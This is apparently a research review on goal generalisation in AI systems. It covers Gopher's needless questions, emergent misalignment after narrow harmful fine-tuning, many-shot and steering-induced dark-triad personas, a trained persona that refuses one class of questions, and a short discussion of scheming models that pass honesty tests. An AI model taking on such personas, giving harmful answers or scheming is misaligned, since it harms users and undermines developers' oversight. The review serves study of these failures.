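The important question about goals is how a model acts in situations that neither the prompt nor the training covered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small networks that learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They trained 108 agents on one goal or on two in succession, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score for each object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never seen in training.

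Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, and features of the first goal remained attractive after training on the second. Brown and Young reproduce this with a simple model. Let φ list an object's features as zeros and ones, w hold a set of learned values, and S describe how readily the network learns each feature. The object's value is φ · Sw. Training on a goal changes w just enough to bring the goal's value up to a target c:

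w_new = w + [(c − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Suppose the network learns all features equally well, the values start at zero, and c is 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. The red cross is now worth 5 and the red ring 4, so the agent would prefer its first goal to the one it learned last.

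A Bayesian learner with exchangeable data would end with the same preferences in either order. The language models in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments gave recent evidence more weight than old evidence, the opposite of the maze agents' tendency. But order explained only a small part of the variation between the maze agents, which were image-processing networks rather than language models. The comparison therefore shows only that learning from a prompt and learning from training can depend on order in different ways.

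Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, set up a case much closer to Bayesian selection. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions differed only in the mark.

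The training had selected Alice, including her refusals. A Bayesian who considered only these two characters would reach the same conclusion. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that reward training can differ from Bayes' rule when two policies do equally well. In their simplified model, the policy that starts out more probable becomes even more probable relative to the other for as long as a worse policy remains.

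Suppose a model follows the anger rule with probability 0.4 and the refund rule with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives useless answers. Its training emails fit both rules. Bayes' rule keeps the odds of the anger rule over the refund rule at 4 to 1, but the reward dynamics raise them to about 10 to 1 by the time useless answers have fallen to 10%. Ambiguous training can therefore strengthen an existing preference, while an ideal Bayesian's preference would not change after seeing ambiguous demonstrations.

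Fine-tuning larger language models on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can lead to harmful answers on other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead used prompts to elicit an evil persona, harmfulness showed no such trend.

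The format of the training data mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models that seemed well behaved after corrective training gave harmful answers again when a prompt contained cues from the original training context.

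Harmful demonstrations can also have broad effects without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of risky financial or sports advice and then asked questions on many subjects. The rate of misaligned responses was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the examples appeared as an assistant's earlier answers than when the same advice appeared in documents. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%, but adding a request to continue in the documents' style raised it to 68% for the financial advice. Several other frontier models showed no difference between the two formats.

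We should therefore not expect a goal given in a prompt to generalize in the same way as one learned by fine-tuning. How far a fine-tuned goal generalizes depends on how the network represents the training situations and on what it learned before. How far a goal demonstrated in a prompt generalizes depends more on whether the model treats the examples as behaviour to continue, and the goal directly influences the model only while the prompt is in context. Li and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence, but an elicited persona does not contain the same information as a set of training examples. A cleaner test would give one model the same ambiguous examples of a goal, once in a prompt and once by fine-tuning, and then present cases where the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

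### Can inductive bias explain high-level aims?

In a forum discussion of how language models generalize, a reader objected that "inductive bias" normally refers to something much more basic than aims such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. We may learn nothing about such aims from a preference for shape over colour, or for small coefficients over large ones. The reader asked whether the term was just a metaphor here, or whether low-level biases could really explain high-level behaviour.

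The researcher who had started the discussion largely agreed and preferred the term "generalization propensities" for the policies a model tends to learn when several would achieve a similar loss. Researchers can measure these propensities directly by training a model on a narrow signal and testing it for a broader trait, as studies of emergent misalignment do. On this view, an account of high-level aims has to be consistent with what is known about simpler biases, but also has to answer questions that those biases leave open.

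This reply is sound as a research method, because researchers can measure a preference between two goals without knowing what produces it. The maze agents show that the levels can sometimes be connected, since a network's greater sensitivity to shape helped predict which objects it would pursue. That worked because the objects had a few known features and the agent's choices were easy to count. Nobody has a comparable list of features for an aim like scheming, and a model that schemed well might behave the same as an honest one on the tests meant to tell them apart.

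## A few-shot calculator and an imitating agent that pursue the wrong goal

In 2022, Shah and colleagues examined two cases much simpler than scheming: a language model that asks needless questions and a game-playing agent that follows a bad guide. In both cases, one sentence is enough to state either the intended goal or the competing one, and one change to the situation makes the two goals lead to different behavior.

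### Ten dialogues with two unknowns

The first experiment used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the letters stand for whole numbers from −9 to 9. The prompt first described a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" by asking for the values of any unknowns and then giving the result. Ten example dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. In one, the user requests q + f, and the computer asks for q, then for f, and then gives the answer.

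Shah and colleagues tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. At each turn, they measured the probability that Gopher would continue with a question ("What's…") or an answer ("The answer is…"), and they graphed these probabilities without listing the values. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for what it needed and then answered. With no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model always asked at least one question before answering.

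Gopher also made ordinary mistakes. In one sample dialogue, it was told that u was −4 and then gave −4 as the value of 6 + u. The needless questions, by contrast, were systematic, and the model usually did the sum correctly afterwards.

### Why more of the same dialogues would not help

The intended goal, "ask about unknowns", has a rival, "always ask first", which means asking at least one question and then asking about any remaining unknowns. Both goals call for the same three replies from the computer in each example dialogue. If each reply has a 5% chance of departing from the goal, the 30 replies have a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, under either goal. As with the four ambiguous emails, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many such dialogues the prompt contains, so only the prior and the written instruction can make one goal more probable than the other.

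The instruction favours the intended goal, since someone who wanted the computer to ask a question every time would be unlikely to describe it as answering once it knows all the values. Suppose this description is 20 times as likely under the intended goal. Then "always ask first" keeps a probability of 0.9 only if its prior odds were 180 to 1. The table starts from those odds and adds dialogues in which the computer immediately answers an expression without unknowns.

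| Evidence in the prompt | Odds, "always ask first" to "ask about unknowns" | Probability of "always ask first" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dialogues with two unknowns | 180 : 1 | 0.99 |
| The same ten and the instruction | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| The same, and one dialogue without unknowns | 9 : 19 | 0.32 |
| The same, and two dialogues without unknowns | 9 : 361 | 0.02 |

Prior odds of 180 to 1 seem implausible. The intended goal is also simpler to state in plain English, so a preference for short descriptions would favour it. More likely, Gopher gave the instruction little weight. If it treated the instruction as only twice as likely under the intended goal as under the other, prior odds of 18 to 1 would be enough. The base model that Si and colleagues tested also gained almost nothing from instructions.

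The last two rows are a prediction rather than a result. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data in general, and they demonstrated its effect with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the far right of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin later placed in the middle. Spreading the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

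### A goal or a surface pattern

The tests with other numbers of unknowns show that Gopher was not just repeating the order of the replies (question, question, answer). In those tests, following that order and going by the number of unknowns left would produce different replies. This rules out the simplest pattern a sceptic could cite to argue that Gopher had no goal and merely continued the text.

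| Test | Reply suggested by position | Reply suggested by unknowns left | Gopher's usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown, second reply | Question | Answer | Answer |
| Three unknowns, third reply | Answer | Question | Question |
| No unknowns, first reply | Question | Answer | Question |

Gopher's replies followed the number of unknowns in the first two tests and position in the last. A more detailed pattern fits all three tests. Gopher asks a question after a line that begins with "Evaluate", and its later replies depend on what is still unknown. The examples strongly support the first half of this pattern. A learner that counted only first replies and started from a uniform prior would estimate the chance of another question as (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.92.

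This pattern and the goal "always ask first" predict the same behaviour in every test that Shah and colleagues ran. Their definition of a goal requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as solving some task, so the sceptic's pattern is a possible mechanism for the goal rather than an alternative to it. But the word "goal" suggests behaviour that persists when the wording changes. A further experiment could replace "Evaluate" with a different request, or have the user refuse to answer "What's 6?". If Gopher then found another way to ask, that would be evidence for more than a pattern. Without such a test, the pattern is the simpler explanation.

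The result is also weak evidence of how often such failures occur. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the research, one of the researchers recalls that the team designed the task to make information-gathering look valuable for its own sake, and that the design worked immediately. Another idea failed. The team expected a model that had summarised news articles to invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall its behaviour was too odd to count as competent pursuit of a goal.

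### A guide that is always wrong

The second experiment used an existing agent and needed no such design. Researchers had trained the agent by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world with obstacles. The correct order changed with every episode. The agent received a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one, and it could observe its rewards. In some training episodes, a guide visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and to remember the order after the guide had gone. Like a model with examples in its prompt, it learned each new task from what it observed.

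Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with a guide that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the guide and collecting penalties, when ideally it would have noticed the penalties and started exploring. Over 100 random episodes, it did far worse on average than an agent that moved at random. It still navigated the obstacles skilfully, whereas it got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down.

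Training had taught the agent that guides are reliable, and no training episode had tested that assumption. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a one-in-a-million probability that a guide is always wrong. Suppose also that, because of occasional slips, the probability of a penalty is 0.95 with such a guide and 0.05 with a reliable one. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the guide is always wrong by 19. After four penalties, the odds are still about 8 to 1 that the guide is reliable, but after five they are about 2.5 to 1 that it is not.

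The agent behaved as if it assigned a zero or extremely small prior probability to the guide being wrong. This is because penalties in training never meant that the guide was wrong, so the agent would have received no reward for learning to draw that conclusion.

Whether this was a failure of goal or of capability depends on what the agent was able to do. Shah and colleagues argue that it could in principle have recognised its mistake from the rewards it observed. But it could have seen the penalties without knowing how to search for the right order while a guide was moving about. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of guides. If a small amount of such training made the agent abandon bad guides, that would show it already had the necessary skills.

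Both experiments are now old. Gopher dates from 2021, and later work on clarifying questions has used other tests instead of repeating the ten dialogues. The results show how an untested assumption can produce competent but unwanted behaviour, but not how a current model would respond to 6 + 2.

### Scoring candidate goals

Gopher and the agent inferred their goals implicitly, as a by-product of predicting text or earning rewards. A system can also list candidate goals and score them against the evidence, which makes the alternatives visible but does not remove the ambiguity. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant watches Alice book two flights. Both times she chooses a non-stop night flight over a cheaper night flight with a stop and a daytime flight with a stop. Alice dislikes stops above all, and she also dislikes high prices and night flights. But her choices are equally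 consistent with liking expensive night flights, as long as she dislikes stops enough. An assistant that settles on the second explanation will later book her the worst flight available.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models identify an agent's goal from its actions. Each problem listed the possible actions, the starting situation, an average of about 14 candidate goals and some of the actions the agent had taken. In one domain, the agent was stacking blocks into one of about 20 arrangements. The models had to divide a total score of 1 among the goals, and an answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it. They compared the models with a conventional method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take at some point. This method scores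 each goal by the share of its landmarks observed so far.

| Method | Accuracy with 10% of actions | With 50% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is partly due to the scoring. Given 10% of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, while the landmark method named 1.3. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o stayed anchored to its prior however much evidence it received. This slightly overstates the result, because GPT-4o named fewer goals as evidence accumulated, and its precision rose from 16% to 32%. But even given every action, it usually picked the wrong goal. The results also do not follow model size or price, since a small open model did better than GPT-5.4.

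Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, applied the same idea to robots that learn from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes short programs, each describing what the demonstrator might have intended, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A planner then estimates how sensible the demonstrated movements would have been if that had been the intention:

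p(program | demonstrations) ∝ p(program) × Π p(demonstration | scene, program)

The vision-language model uses these scores to propose better programs. In a new room, the robot runs the best program and plans new movements instead of copying the old ones. Its success rate was higher than that of systems in which a vision-language model planned without this scoring, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 points with three.

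Such scoring works when a demonstration would be wasteful under the wrong goal. It would not have helped with Gopher's ten dialogues, because both questions were necessary whichever goal the user had. Only p(program) could have helped there, if the proposing model's probabilities reflected that people rarely want questions for their own sake.

### Using language to rule out explanations

Language can distinguish between goals that fit a demonstration equally well. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug around a laptop, on a path 3 units longer than the direct one. A common model of human behaviour makes a path's probability proportional to exp(−cost). If cost were just length and these were the only two paths, the person would take the detour with probability e⁻³/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05. The person therefore probably cared about something besides length. But if the detour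 also led away from the table, the movement alone doesn't show which object mattered.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had a language model read the user's instruction and mark which parts of the scene were relevant. The robot then learned a reward function, a formula that scores possible movements, by minimising

loss on the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant parts of the scene change

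For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the second term penalises any formula whose score depends on where the table is. This rules out many formulas that fit the demonstrations. On average, the method needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction only as an extra input.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the user says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. On preferences not used in the initial training, the full method chose the better of two movements 21.4% more often than the older method did with the ambiguous instructions. On a real arm, it reduced the reward lost through bad choices by 44.8%. The ambiguity test was easy, however, because each preference involved only one of three things: the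 table, the laptop or the person.

### When a question is worth asking

If neither actions nor words settle the goal, the system can ask. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard formula from decision theory for the value of a question:

value = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

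Gopher's question "What's 6?" has a value of zero because no answer could improve the result, so asking it is a mistake if it inconveniences the user at all. Asking about a real unknown is much more valuable. If a correct result is worth 1 and the unknown is equally likely to be any whole number from −9 to 9, a guess is right 1 time in 19, so asking instead of guessing raises the expected value by 18/19, or about 0.95.

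In the email example, after the four ambiguous emails, the anger rule has a probability of 0.8 and the refund rule 0.2. If following the right rule is worth 1 and following the wrong one is worth 0, acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8. Asking the shop owner which rule applies raises that to 1, so the model should ask if the drawback of interrupting the owner is smaller than the 0.2 gained.

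Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a similar rule into a cooking robot. It measures uncertainty about the person's goal by entropy and asks when

−Σ p(goal) log p(goal) > interruption cost × log(number of plausible goals)

The penalty for asking is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row. If the robot gave two goals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it would ask whenever the penalty was below 0.72. It decides whether to ask based on how uncertain it is, and considers how much an answer would help only when choosing what to ask. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait, because either answer rules out one of them.

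In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot's best guess at the recipe was right 57.5% of the time when it asked no questions and 75.2% when it asked about two per session. Asking questions also reduced mistaken steps from 4.9 to 4.1. With a larger language model, the robot that asked questions guessed right 78.9% of the time and made 3.1 mistaken steps. The simulated cooks never made errors or changed their minds, and only three trials involved real people.

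Training can also improve the questions a model asks. Pranav M R and colleagues removed details from descriptions of images and rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask as many questions as there were missing details, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so it had learned to ask better ones.

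The improvement also held for 76 people who tried to recreate a picture with the model's help. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the original, and their results were closer to the target. But in this study the model asked a question at every turn and the people decided when to stop. In simulations where the model chose when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the number of questions was fixed.

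Other models ask too little, which is the opposite of Gopher's mistake. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models maths problems with a missing premise or goal. The models asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases, and in about 50% when the prompt told them to ask. When they did ask, their questions were fairly accurate, so deciding to ask was the harder part. When the goal was missing, they mostly failed by hallucinating.

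Choosing the right question becomes harder in complex problems. In *QuestBench* (2025), models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the one useful question from a list. They scored near the maximum on simple maths but struggled to exceed 50% on logic and planning, and worked examples did not consistently help. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested newer open models on hidden intentions in tasks shared by a person and a robot. On average, Mistral-Small-24B asked six questions, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma-4-26B two. Most questions were about how the robot's plans fitted the person's goal, and less than a fifth of Qwen's only clarified the goal.

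Even a system that calculates the value of a question perfectly uses its own probabilities to do so. If the model in the email example gave the anger rule a probability of 0.99, it would value a question at 0.01 and probably not ask, although an owner who wanted refund requests would gain a lot from being asked. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every goal that fits the examples and deferring to a person whenever those goals disagree. This would have caught the calm refund request, but they warn that requiring unanimity can make a system too cautious. If the system instead weights the goals by their probability, whether it asks once again depends on the prior.

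## Language models that adopt a persona from yes-or-no answers

The value of a clarifying question depends on the probability a model gives each goal beforehand. One way to estimate these probabilities is to count how many demonstrations it takes to change the model's behavior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, applies this idea to personas. The prompt shows an assistant answering personal questions as, for instance, a narcissist would, and the model then answers one more. The model keeps giving its usual answers after a few demonstrations but switches to the narcissist's answers after more, and most of the change happens within a limited range of demonstration counts.

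### Up to 128 answers in character

Each persona comes with 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona would answer yes to half and no to the other half, so a model can't imitate it by always agreeing. The five main personas are psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism (together known as the "dark triad"), moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues wanted personas that chat models rarely adopt by themselves but can imitate almost perfectly after enough examples.

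The researchers presented the examples as earlier exchanges in a chat, with the persona's answers in the assistant's turns. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 examples, and the researchers drew 100 random selections for each of 25 prompt lengths. They then recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next answer.

The three models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, all tuned for chat. A control task without a persona used sentences from financial news and permuted the three sentiment labels, so that each label took on another's meaning. The probability of following the new labels rose along the same kind of S-shaped curve as the probability of giving a persona's answer.

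### From log odds to a sudden switch

Let c be the persona and c′ the model's usual behaviour. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each answer it fails to predict. Every answer in the prompt fits the persona, and c′ predicts the opposite answer each time, so each example adds the same amount of evidence for the persona over c′. The total evidence is proportional to the number of examples, N.

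Language models learn more slowly than this. Earlier studies found that the loss on the nth example in a long prompt falls as a power of n, roughly L(n) ≈ L(∞) + A n^(−α). Adding up the part that shrinks gives

Σ A n^(−α) ≈ [A / (1 − α)] N^(1−α) = γ N^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues thus apply to the examples in a prompt the discount that Wurgaft and colleagues had used for pretraining:

log odds = b + γ N^(1−α)

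Here b is the log prior odds. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log odds of z into a probability, which the researchers take to be the probability of the persona's answer.

If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N. With prior log odds of −6, the persona starts with a probability of about 1 in 400, and the two hypotheses become equally probable at 36 examples, when √N = 6. With prior log odds of −8, the persona starts at about 1 in 3,000 and reaches even odds at 64 examples.

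| Examples | Probability of the persona's answer, prior log odds −6 | Probability of the persona's answer, prior log odds −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

The 36th example adds less than a tenth as much evidence as the first. The switch there looks sudden because the same change in log odds moves the probability much more near 50% than near zero. Lowering the prior delays the switch but does not prevent it. With the lower prior, a developer who tried only 16 examples would see a 2% chance of the persona's answer and could easily conclude that the model would never adopt the persona.

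### Steering as a change of prior

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it processes a prompt. To compute the vector, Bigelow and colleagues took the average activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They then multiplied the vector by a chosen strength m and added it at a single layer.

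To connect this with Bayes' rule, they assume that the log odds of the persona are a linear function of the activations. Adding m times the vector then changes the log odds by a constant multiple of m, whatever the prompt contains. The prior is also a term that doesn't depend on the examples, so they interpret steering as a change of prior. The full equation is

log odds = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

where a measures how strongly the model responds to steering. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model should switch:

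N* = [−(b + a m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b is −8 and a is 2 in the earlier example, steering with a strength of 1 moves the switch from 64 examples to 36, and a strength of −1 moves it to 100. Without examples, the positive steering raises the probability of the persona's answer from 0.0003 to 0.002, a change too small for a user to notice. After 50 examples, the same steering raises the probability from 0.28 to 0.74.

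Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the average probabilities for each combination of model and dataset. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out a group of neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths.

| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
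| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits that models readily show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Permuted sentiment labels | 0.96 |

The effects of examples and steering added up in log odds, as the equation requires. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.97. The larger Llama model, included in the March 2026 version of the paper, followed the same equation but began to match a persona after only a few examples.

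Additivity has limits. When the steering was too strong, the probability drifted towards 50% even in long prompts, so the model no longer followed either the persona or its usual behaviour. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

The equation also can't show whether steering changes a prior or adds evidence, because both descriptions give the same predictions here. An instruction at the start of a prompt would contribute a constant too, and the earlier calculation with punctuation labels treated an instruction as evidence. Calling the constant a "prior" is reasonable, but it is the researchers' interpretation.

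### How much the discount matters

An ideal Bayesian who expected 5% of answers to be slips would multiply the odds by 19 after each example, adding about 2.9 to the log odds. Log odds that started at −6 would then become positive at the third example instead of the 36th. Such a large discount could be reasonable for a learner that doubted whether the examples were independent, but Bigelow and colleagues chose theirs to match observed learning curves and did not derive it from such assumptions.

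The form of the discount determines whether a low prior only delays the switch to the persona or prevents it. In the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B discounted old flips so heavily that all the flips together had only about eight times the weight of the latest one. If persona examples worked that way and each was worth 1 when new, the evidence could never exceed about 8.3, which is too little to overcome prior log odds of −9. A sum that grows as a power of the number of examples has no such limit. The power law fits the persona data better for up to 128 examples, but applying it beyond that is extrapolation.

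Bigelow and colleagues also note that their equation fits averages across prompts better than it fits individual prompts. If each of 100 prompts made the model switch abruptly, but at a different length, their average would still be a smooth curve. Where that average is 50%, half the prompts might produce the persona's answer almost every time and the other half almost never. For a single prompt, N* therefore predicts the typical switching point, but it is not evidence that the model ever gives each answer half the time.

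### A scaling law with a prior in it

Other S-shaped curves might fit just as well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this by comparing a formula derived from Bayes' rule with three rivals. A scaling law predicts performance from a quantity such as model size or, here, the number of examples, n. For a task that competes with one alternative, their law is

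p(next example) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

- ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the right task and the alternative.
- P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each gives to an example of the right task.
- K is the efficiency of learning, or how many ideal Bayesian updates one example is worth.

This is the posterior predictive for examples that are all equally informative. Suppose that P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.3, K is 0.1 and the prior on the right task, ρ₊, is 0.01. Each example multiplies the odds of the right task by 3^0.1, or about 1.12, so its probability reaches one half after about 42 examples. With a prior of 0.001, this takes about 63 examples.

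In this law, every tenfold cut in a small prior delays the switch by about the same number of examples, here 21. In the square-root example, the delay grows with each cut. Starting from log odds of −6, the first tenfold cut in the odds delays the switch by 33 examples and the next by 44. The two formulas therefore give different predictions of how long a very low prior delays the switch, even if they fit the same short prompts.

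Arora and colleagues tested the laws on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic language with five hidden concepts, and on seven chat models from the Gemma and Llama families with up to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the typical error as a share of the average probability, so lower is better.

| Law | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, forecast from the first 5% of points | Seven chat models |
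|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law was clearly best at extrapolating from short prompts to long ones on GINC. On the chat models, the logistic law fitted slightly but significantly better, and most other differences were not significant. Arora and colleagues therefore call the Bayesian interpretation compatible with real models' behaviour but do not claim to have proved it.

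Their law has the advantage that its terms have meanings researchers can sometimes check. The five GINC concepts were equally common in training, and the priors fitted for them were roughly equal, though noisy. The fitted efficiency also rose with example length, as Xie and colleagues' theory predicts. Nobody can check the fitted priors of a chat model this way, because its true prior is unknown.

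### What post-training changes

Arora and colleagues used these terms to ask whether post-training removes a model's knowledge of a behaviour or only makes the behaviour less probable at the outset. They first fine-tuned the GINC transformers on documents from just one of the five concepts. A little of this training changed the models' priors substantially but left their knowledge of each concept largely intact. The priors shifted abruptly once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models.

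A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. On GINC, DPO also changed the probabilities within every concept, and even the favoured concept's own examples became less probable. Post-training can therefore change more than the model's prior over concepts.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On tests of unwanted behaviour, the tuned model had a lower fitted prior, but its posterior still approached one with more examples. Many examples can therefore bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes the prior over tasks, possibly because it uses so much less computation than pretraining.

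This conclusion depends on separating the prior from the other terms, which can be difficult. In the example above, cutting the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the predicted probability without examples only from 0.306 to 0.301. A lower learning efficiency could delay the switch as much as a lower prior would. The two explanations differ mainly in how steeply the curve rises, so noisy data could make one look like the other.

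*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found evidence inside a model that is consistent with this conclusion. It extracted steering vectors for four traits from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining checkpoints, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Post-training had changed how strongly the model expressed a trait, with most of the suppression at the DPO stage, but had not replaced the direction that represented it. This doesn't show that everything the model had learned about a persona survived post-training.

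In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the Bayesian description to all of training. In their account, pretraining produces a distribution over personas drawn from the people, fictional characters and AI systems in the text. Post-training then supplies evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each training answer raises the probability of personas that would have given it and lowers that of the others. The resulting posterior is still a distribution over personas, and it serves as the prior that a user's prompt updates.

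The persona selection model explains why training a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Suppose a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to add a vulnerability unasked, but both would add one on request. An unrequested vulnerability then favours the malicious persona by a likelihood ratio of 20, while a requested one has a ratio of 1 and favours neither persona.

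Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether something other than the Assistant persona also directs a model's behaviour. Nobody has measured how probable each persona makes a given training answer. Without those measurements, it is easier to find a persona that explains a surprising result than to predict the result.

### Equal answers, unequal evidence

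If a model held a posterior, its current answer and its response to new evidence would both follow from it. Falck and colleagues' martingale test showed that large models don't update exactly this way. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a further consequence with coin flips. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 after 4 heads in 8 flips and also after 32 in 64. If 12 of the next 16 flips are heads, the first estimate rises to 0.65 but the second only to 0.55, because it is based on more evidence.

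The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a record of 64 coin flips or a summary of the number of heads and tails. They then added new flips and calculated how much weight each model gave the original information, measured in flips. The correct weight was 64 for both. Depending on the model and the question, the record's weight ranged from 20 to 53 and the summary's from 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

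Reasoning largely removed the error. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, they treated the record and the summary as each worth 58 to 67 observations. Results were mixed for closed models, which the researchers could study only through their replies. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary about half to three quarters of the weight it gave the record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated each as worth close to 64 observations. Li and colleagues conclude that models usually re-estimate the weight of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count.

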